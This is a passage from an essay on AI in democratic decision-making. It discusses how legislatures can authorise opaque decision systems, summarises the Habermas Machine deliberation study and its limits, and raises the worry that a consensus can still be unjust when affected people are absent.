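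Democracies already accept some decisions that most citizens can't follow. Juries usually give no reasons, and central banks set interest rates using models that few voters understand. People can accept these bodies partly because legislatures created them, limited their powers and can change them. A legislature could similarly authorise the care program if it debated the definition of need in public, published the error rates and let applicants appeal to a human panel. That would answer much of Danaher's worry, though less of it if the panel nearly always deferred to the program.

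### Helping people to agree

AI can also contribute to politics without deciding anything. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that they named the Habermas Machine. Jürgen Habermas is a philosopher who grounds the legitimacy of laws in free discussion among equals. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom considered political questions in four steps:

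1. Each member privately wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used these predictions to select the most promising.
4. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions for them to choose from.

More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' views tended to move closer together. The most successful statements included the minority's criticisms while respecting the majority's position. The human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals, so the study doesn't show that the machine would outperform an experienced mediator.

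This use of AI avoids several of the objections to deference. The woman can't check the chatbot's pharmacology, but she can judge very well whether a statement is one she can accept. The method also guards against an average that is nobody's view, because people would give a low ranking to a compromise they all disliked. She, her brother and her father could each write down what they want and see whether the machine can find an arrangement that all three would endorse. The father would then have a say in a decision that binds him, which he wouldn't have if his daughter just followed a chatbot's advice.

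But people can agree on something unjust, especially if those who would suffer from it are absent. If five slave traders in 1700 had used the machine to draft a statement on how to run the trade, it might have faithfully included the objections of a trader who wanted larger rations on the ships, without including any from the people they enslaved.
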